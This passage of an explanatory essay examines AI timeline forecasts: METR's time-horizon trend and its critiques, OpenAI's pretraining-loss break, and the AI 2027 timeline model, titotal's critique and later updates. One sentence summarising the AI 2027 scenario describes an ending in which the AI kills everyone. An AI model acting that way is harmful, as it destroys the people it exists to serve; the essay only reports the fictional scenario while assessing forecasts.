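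The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). A straight line fitted to the leading models shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for AI shifts all the horizons in the same direction.

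### A month-long task

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, 91 times o3's horizon, so reaching it takes 6.5 doublings. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days over the whole period, but 143 days when they used only the models of 2024. The date depends on which doubling time is used and on how success is defined. The last column shows the result if horizons on real work are ten times shorter than on METR's tasks.

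| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success, with horizons five times shorter | 50% success, with horizons ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | December 2028 | April 2030 | November 2030 |
| 143 days | November 2027 | September 2028 | February 2029 |

The researchers' own central estimate was mid-2029, a little later than the first date in the table, because they extended the fitted line and o3 was above it. All six dates in the table fall within three years of each other, whereas in Cotra's model the choice of horizon length alone moved the date by 27 years. As with compute, faster growth makes errors in the starting point matter less, which is an advantage of this method.

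The narrow range depends on the trend continuing, which the measurements don't guarantee. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so the exponential is just a pattern in the plotted results. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute could slow the trend, and that training for long tasks or AI-assisted research could speed it up. Their 80% interval for the month-long task was only about two years wide because it covered only sampling noise and choices of method. It left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which they wrote accounted for most of their uncertainty.

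The claim that a month-long horizon means automated research depends on another premise. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who had a month for a task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. They also noted that a new employee starts to be useful after about a month. But Ngo was describing an AI that could do this in every field, and METR measured software and research tasks. A model could pass the one-month mark of 167 hours and still be unable to run a research project, if choosing what to investigate is harder for AI than carrying out the investigation.

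### Whose hours, and how often?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes hired professionals who are skilled but have never seen the task before, whereas most engineers work on code they already know. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. At those ratios, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to between about half an hour and an hour and a half of a maintainer's time. METR accepts that familiarity makes this difference, and compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

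Averaging only the successful human attempts to get a task's length creates another problem. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and the rest did not count. By 2026 METR had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of these had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast date by six to eight months. The slope could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people.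 Those tasks would then take an ordinary engineer longer than the records show, and the horizon would have grown faster than the graph suggests. METR had not released the data needed to test this.

Nguyen and Fithian found a flaw in the scale itself. Their statistical model estimates how hard each task is for AI, and this difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may come from leading models crossing this flat stretch. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the leading models passed 30 minutes in the next two years. The flat stretch can hardly explain fast growth in later models, which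 were already past that point.

The choice of 50% success attracts more complaints than any of these issues. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the system, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. It matters less for a forecast, because the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so a stricter standard delays the forecast date while barely changing the growth rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of finishing every task of that length.

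On its results page, METR also warns against several misreadings. A time horizon is not how long an AI can work unsupervised. It is also not how long the AI takes, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A thousand one-hour problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, because separate people could solve them at the same time. An eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

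### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is METR's best reply to the objection that the trend appears only because the tasks are tidy, but it is limited because a computer could score even the messiest tasks. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the results as a whole.

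METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar growth in time horizons outside software, in fields including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, although the data were weaker and the horizons differed widely between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

By late 2026 critics could compare the graph with figures from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The METR figures are partly estimates, because Naam derived them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. But only a very large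 error in the conversion could close either gap.

The gap's effect on forecast dates depends on whether it is growing. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about two years at 143 days each. If it stayed constant, AI would reach a month of real work about two years after it reached a month on METR's tasks, and the graph would still be a useful guide. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, real work follows a slower trend and the extrapolations' error grows every year, but four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether he is.

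Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a more direct test. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Faster growth and a test running out of tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above their trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and suggested that growth had sped up in 2024. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with the larger task suite and new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the old margins of error. The doubling time was 196 days for the full period, close to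 the original figure, but about 131 days for models since 2023. For the most recent models alone, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

Other measures show mostly similar trends. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used AI estimates of how long tasks in the separate WeirdML benchmark would take humans, found that the length of tasks AI can finish doubled about every five months from mid-2023 to early 2026. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on the fourth, also based on WeirdML, did not accelerate, possibly because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

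Measurements so far have been closer to the faster trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about 5 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and a doubling every 143 days gives about 8 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for that model. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

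She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough that the model failed them, and the human times for the longest were often guesses. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, and going from 12 hours to a month takes 3.8, so uncertainty about the current horizon had become almost as large as the gap a forecaster needed to extrapolate across. The choice of analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less.

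METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are slow to make, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph in May, it included the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

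In its evaluations of later models, METR replaced the single number with broader judgements. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. In November METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. These later judgements may be as sound as the graph, but outsiders have less information to check them with. METR keeps some of its tasks private, but it had published the graph's results and analysis code, which ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed.

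In November, METR published results from a broader set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a small sample of research work, but it bears directly on the premise that AI with a long enough time horizon will automate research.

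METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so how much weight outside readers give the estimate depends largely on how much they trust METR.

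In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a more ordinary explanation. The length of tasks that OpenAI's models could finish began growing about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models made a similar shift in late 2025. If each company speeds up once, when it masters the same training method, an observer who follows whichever company is ahead sees two accelerations and may expect a third. Under this explanation, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new rate, whereas it could accelerate further if AI speeds up its own development.

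### A fitted line that broke upward

That November, METR had the same problem interpreting a different kind of data. Before developers teach a language model to reason or follow instructions, they pretrain it to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed this loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress and published the figures for OpenAI's own models.

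OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the later progress.

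The same forecaster would also have missed much of what happened before the break. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Over roughly that period, the longest horizon METR had measured rose from about four minutes to about five hours. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, and does not show up in loss. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

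In 2026 the mismatch was reversed: loss broke from its trend, but ECI and METR's own capability index, MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch arose because models differ in how much they gain from writing long outputs before they answer. The researchers proposed this in a note that had received less review than METR's usual reports.

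The break may also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. A dozen or so models provide little data for estimating two slopes and the date when the trend changes from one to the other.

If the break is real, its cause matters more for a forecast than its size. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once, starting with a model from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that model as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If gw is right, the line should soon flatten, because the backlog of improvements will run out. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research,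 the line should stay steep or get steeper. Fitting a line to the data up to November 2026 cannot show which will happen.

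## 2025 and 2026: the AI 2027 timeline model and its graph

In April 2025, a few weeks after METR published its trend, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario of where AI progress might lead. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and its AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. In one ending the company races ahead and the AI kills everyone, and in the other it slows down and people survive. The scenario reached a very large audience. One of its five research supplements is a numerical model of when the key event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", would happen.

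*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as a company's best research engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

### From 15 minutes to ten years

The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's time horizon trend, using the stricter 80% success rate. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. In METR's data, the doubling time was about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the faster figure was based on only a few models.

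Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people whose times set the human baseline were not the best engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

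If horizons double every 4.5 months from March 2025, they reach 1.5 months in December 2028, after 10 doublings, and 10 years in April 2031, after 16.3 doublings. Both dates are later than the scenario's, but two further assumptions bring them forward.

In the model's superexponential runs, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months and the tenth 1.7. Horizons in these runs reach a month and a half in August 2027 and ten years in April 2028. Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They gave ordinary exponential growth 45% and 50% respectively, and both gave a gradual slowdown 10%.

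The other assumption is that AI speeds up AI research. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5 in Lifland's median case and by 5.5 in Jurkovic's. The model attributes half of all progress to algorithms and half to compute, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress about 4.75 times as fast. Every run includes a speedup from AI, so even the "exponential" runs accelerate.

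### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning problems, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work at an AI company. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap still to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
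|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times more copies, thirty times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

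The figures are median estimates in months, assuming the 2024 rate of progress, and the ranges around them are wide. Lifland's range for working without ready-made tests is 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than the ones for task length and for cost and speed, which are based on some data.

The computer then drew values at random from all these ranges, thousands of times, and recorded when each run reached a superhuman coder.

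| Median date (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjusting for everything else | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row allows for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, and the supplement does not explain how the forecasters arrived at its figures. Lifland's final median was three years later than the scenario's date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page saying that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

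### A curve that reaches infinity in 2028

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Its best-known point concerns the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each one after it is shorter by a fraction a, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds T / a, which is 45 months when T is 4.5 months and a is 0.1. The curve therefore passes every possible horizon, even a trillion years, by December 2028, and after that date the formula gives meaningless answers. As titotal accepted, this need not rule the curve out, because the simulation stops using it once the horizon reaches the chosen threshold. But the limit depends only on T and a, not on the level AI has reached so far.

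A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival time for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The table repeats the test with the model's central values and Lifland's ten-year threshold, leaving out the help from AI and the smaller adjustments.

| Starting horizon in March 2025 | Doublings to ten years | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
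|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | July 2033 | August 2028 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | September 2044 | December 2028 |

Making the AI of 2025 sixty billion times worse delays the superexponential date by eight months and the date in the constant column by more than thirteen years. This is why the full simulation's median moved so far while its peak did not move. The writers' most likely year was 2027, which was the peak and not their median, so their defence of that date relied on the part of the output that responded least to how capable AI systems were.

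The superexponential date still depends on the measured doubling time. Horizons reach ten years after 57 months using METR's figure of 7 months for the whole period, and after 29 months using its figure of 3.5 months for recent models. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a similar effect, but it isn't based on any measurement. Changing the 10% to 5% gives 51 months, and changing it to 15% gives 28. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for most of their inputs, but in the April version they used a fixed number for this one.

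Lifland answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. He thought the case for superexponential growth was stronger at long horizons, so anyone who believed that AI had a horizon of only 15 nanoseconds should also consider such growth much less likely. This is a reasonable answer to the 15-nanosecond example, but it confirms that the link between the starting horizon and the forecast date was in the forecaster's judgement and not in the code. Lifland's next version added the link by making superexponential growth more probable as horizons get longer.

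### Why 10%?

The supplement gave four reasons for expecting superexponential growth, and titotal found all of them weak. One was that METR's data showed faster growth since 2024, but there were few data points, and a one-off gain from training models as agents would produce the same pattern. Another was that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because a shrinking delay brings the later release dates closer together. Lifland agreed, and the supplement now describes the argument as mistaken. A third was that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, but Lifland and Jurkovic themselves doubted that this would ever happen under METR's definition.

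The remaining reason, and the crux of the dispute, is that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require less new skill than going from one day to two. Lifland thought it likely that an AI that could do a hundred years of work would need little more to do a thousand. titotal replied that a person who takes on a very long task spends years of it learning, whereas the AIs of the time would need new data and new training. With the model's central values, horizons go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, even without help from AI research assistants, and titotal could not see what would change in that time. Neither had measurements for tasks that long. Even if Lifland is right that the doublings get easier, his argument doesn't establish by how much, and it would fit 3% as well as 10%.

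When titotal ran the formula for AI's speed-up of AI research backwards, it implied that help from AI had made progress about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up in algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a coding error that accounts for this kind of mismatch. They had meant the extra speed (the multiplier minus 1) to grow exponentially from almost nothing, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. Halfway through the rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The error had moved the median forecast about nine months earlier.

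titotal's complaint about the second method was that its benchmark hardly entered it. The supplement fits an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and finds that AI will match the best humans in 2026. The simulation never uses that result, because each forecaster typed in a range of dates directly: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them there and apologised. Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges, and defended adjusting a fit by judgement. He later thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model at all, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's trend.

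### The graph

The website also showed a graph of time horizons, with a curve rising steeply through METR's data to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander publicly presented the graph as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted that a newly measured model was consistent with it.

titotal found that the curve came from neither method. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. It also left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland explained that the curve was only meant to convey the rough idea. He then plotted actual runs of the simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the graph did not represent them, and apologised for it.

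*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, compares METR's later measurements with the curve on the graph and with a typical model run that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the model run, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve. Anyone who judged the forecast by its graph would therefore have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, when it was on schedule by the model's timeline.

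The score of 1.04 and the model's doubling time of 4.5 months both count in its favour. METR later estimated a doubling time of about 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, which is much closer to Lifland and Jurkovic's figure than to the seven-month trend. This agreement is hardly any evidence for the superexponential curve, though. With the model's central values, a 15-minute horizon grows in ten months to 70 minutes if the doubling time is constant and to 78 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. METR's margins of error are far wider than that eight-minute difference.

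### Six stories for the same data

titotal made the same point in advance by drawing six curves that a plausible argument could reconcile with METR's data. Some of the arguments involve ignoring part of it.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest models don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 curve with Jurkovic's values and help from AI | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
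| The faster growth since 2024 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently and never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off when easy gains run out | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The fourth is the most instructive, because it has three adjustable numbers, as does a version of the superexponential curve that titotal fitted to the data directly. The two fit METR's eleven data points about equally well. By 2030 one gives a horizon of a few months and the other has already passed infinity.

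Events have since made the fastest projection less likely. In August 2026 the scenario's forecasters still put the median date for a somewhat less demanding milestone at November 2027 or later. Most of the other projections remain possible. The data rule out only the extremes, so choosing among the rest depends on an argument about how AI develops.

### "Least bad"

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and Lifland thought theirs was the least bad timeline model anyone had published. He argued that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let other people correct it or build on it, as titotal had just done. He also thought it important to make a best guess for every relevant factor, including those nobody had measured. A model that leaves out AI speeding up research in effect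 assumes that the speed-up is zero.

A version that Lifland had prepared in May, mostly before the critique, already gave later dates. It moved the median of the time horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029, and that of the gaps method from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest cause in both was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months in one and 8 in the other. Both versions still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. Someone who accepted everything else but ruled out superexponential growth, except where it came from AI's help, would still get more than 10%.

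One commenter on the critique asked what model titotal would recommend instead, since people have to make decisions somehow, if he thought this one too shoddy to base life decisions on. The critique had declined to offer a model, and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Another commenter thought the model might be good enough to show that nobody should dismiss 2027, but not good enough to justify moving a large share of the world's charitable money towards preparing for it. That seems right. Small precautions make sense whether the probability is 10% or 40%, but the difference could change the decision for someone thinking of leaving a degree or spending their savings, and the model cannot reliably distinguish those probabilities.

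A critic on LessWrong rejected Lifland's comparison with other models altogether. He had given some weight to the fact that well-informed people with good track records expected AI soon. But he had understood the graphs as extrapolations of trends, and when he learned that the forecasters had set the important numbers by intuition, he saw the graphs as a different kind of evidence. Lifland mostly agreed with the distinction, though he thought METR's data supported the model more than the critic allowed. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but had probably tuned them implicitly to some extent.

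### What the model added to the story

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, Lifland said its date came from Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, not from the model. The model did change its makers' forecasts. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, in significant part because of the model, but the scenario kept its original year. Lifland's expected date moved earlier as a result of the modelling, then later again with the May version.

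A narrative has to happen in a particular year, and AI 2027 put its most dramatic events in 2027. The supplement gave later dates that the story alone would have hidden. Lifland's median was 2030, and FutureSearch's forecasters, working with the same list of gaps, got 2033. Publishing the code let outsiders find the model's weaknesses in a few weeks.

Those same figures suggest that a reader with no view on the model's inputs should update little on its output. The same structure can give 2027 or 2032, depending on who chooses the inputs. If forecasters who already expected AI around 2027 would probably have produced a model that peaks near that year even if the true date were 2035, then the peak is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. METR's trend deserves more weight, but it was already available from METR without the model.

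Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the AI 2027 supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and that people could read too much into this. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning about the model's intuitive parameters because he feared that readers outside his own intellectual circle would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, eight months after the scenario was published, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

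### Marking their own work

The AI 2027 scenario was easier to test than the timeline model because it made concrete predictions for every few months. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
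| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| AI noticeably speeding up AI research | About as much at the end of the year as the writers had first assumed for the start |

The headline figure of 65% depends on how the project combined the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, so the project averaged within categories such as compute and revenue before averaging across them. It explained this choice in a footnote and said that it cared more about capabilities than compute, which is sensible. But weighting all fifteen predictions equally, which is just as simple, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

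Converting a pace into a date also requires assuming that events will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. The scenario put the progression from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. On this assumption, the project moved it to between late 2027 and mid-2029, and then to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. The weakest result was for AI's help with research, which drives everything in the scenario's final year, but an average across categories gives it no extra weight.

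AI 2027 predicted faster AI progress than occurred, but most other forecasts underestimated it by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress. Readers who moved partway from those forecasts towards AI 2027 ended up closer to what happened.

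### The successor model

At the end of December 2025, the project replaced the timeline model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding, then the automation of choosing what research to do, and then the growth that follows. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, so the forecasters still had to choose a threshold and decide how superexponential the trend was.

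Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in the first months of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", among them that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one using AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method takes the amount above 1 and lets it double at a steady rate:

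months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This method has no infinity in it, and its target is easier to interpret than a ten-year task. But nobody knew the current uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to about April 2030.

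All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. As with Cotra's anchors, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share the rest of the model and one person chose all their inputs. Lifland and colleagues say they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. Their overall medians were still more than two years apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They also raised their estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted.

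### November 2026

Less than three months later the forecasts jumped, because METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, the estimate came from an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose at about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and called that figure highly uncertain.

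Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The group also put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

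Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the successor model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so either the model was wrong, the 1.7 figure is wrong, or something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues say the model was wrong and list possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion about which are correct.

One of their new forecasts nevertheless comes from the same model. They kept only the simulated histories in which AI gave a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. This is the standard way to update a trusted model, but here it relies on the few runs with the most extreme inputs, and the model's makers think it has a fault they cannot yet identify. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Their simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on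 those runs, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

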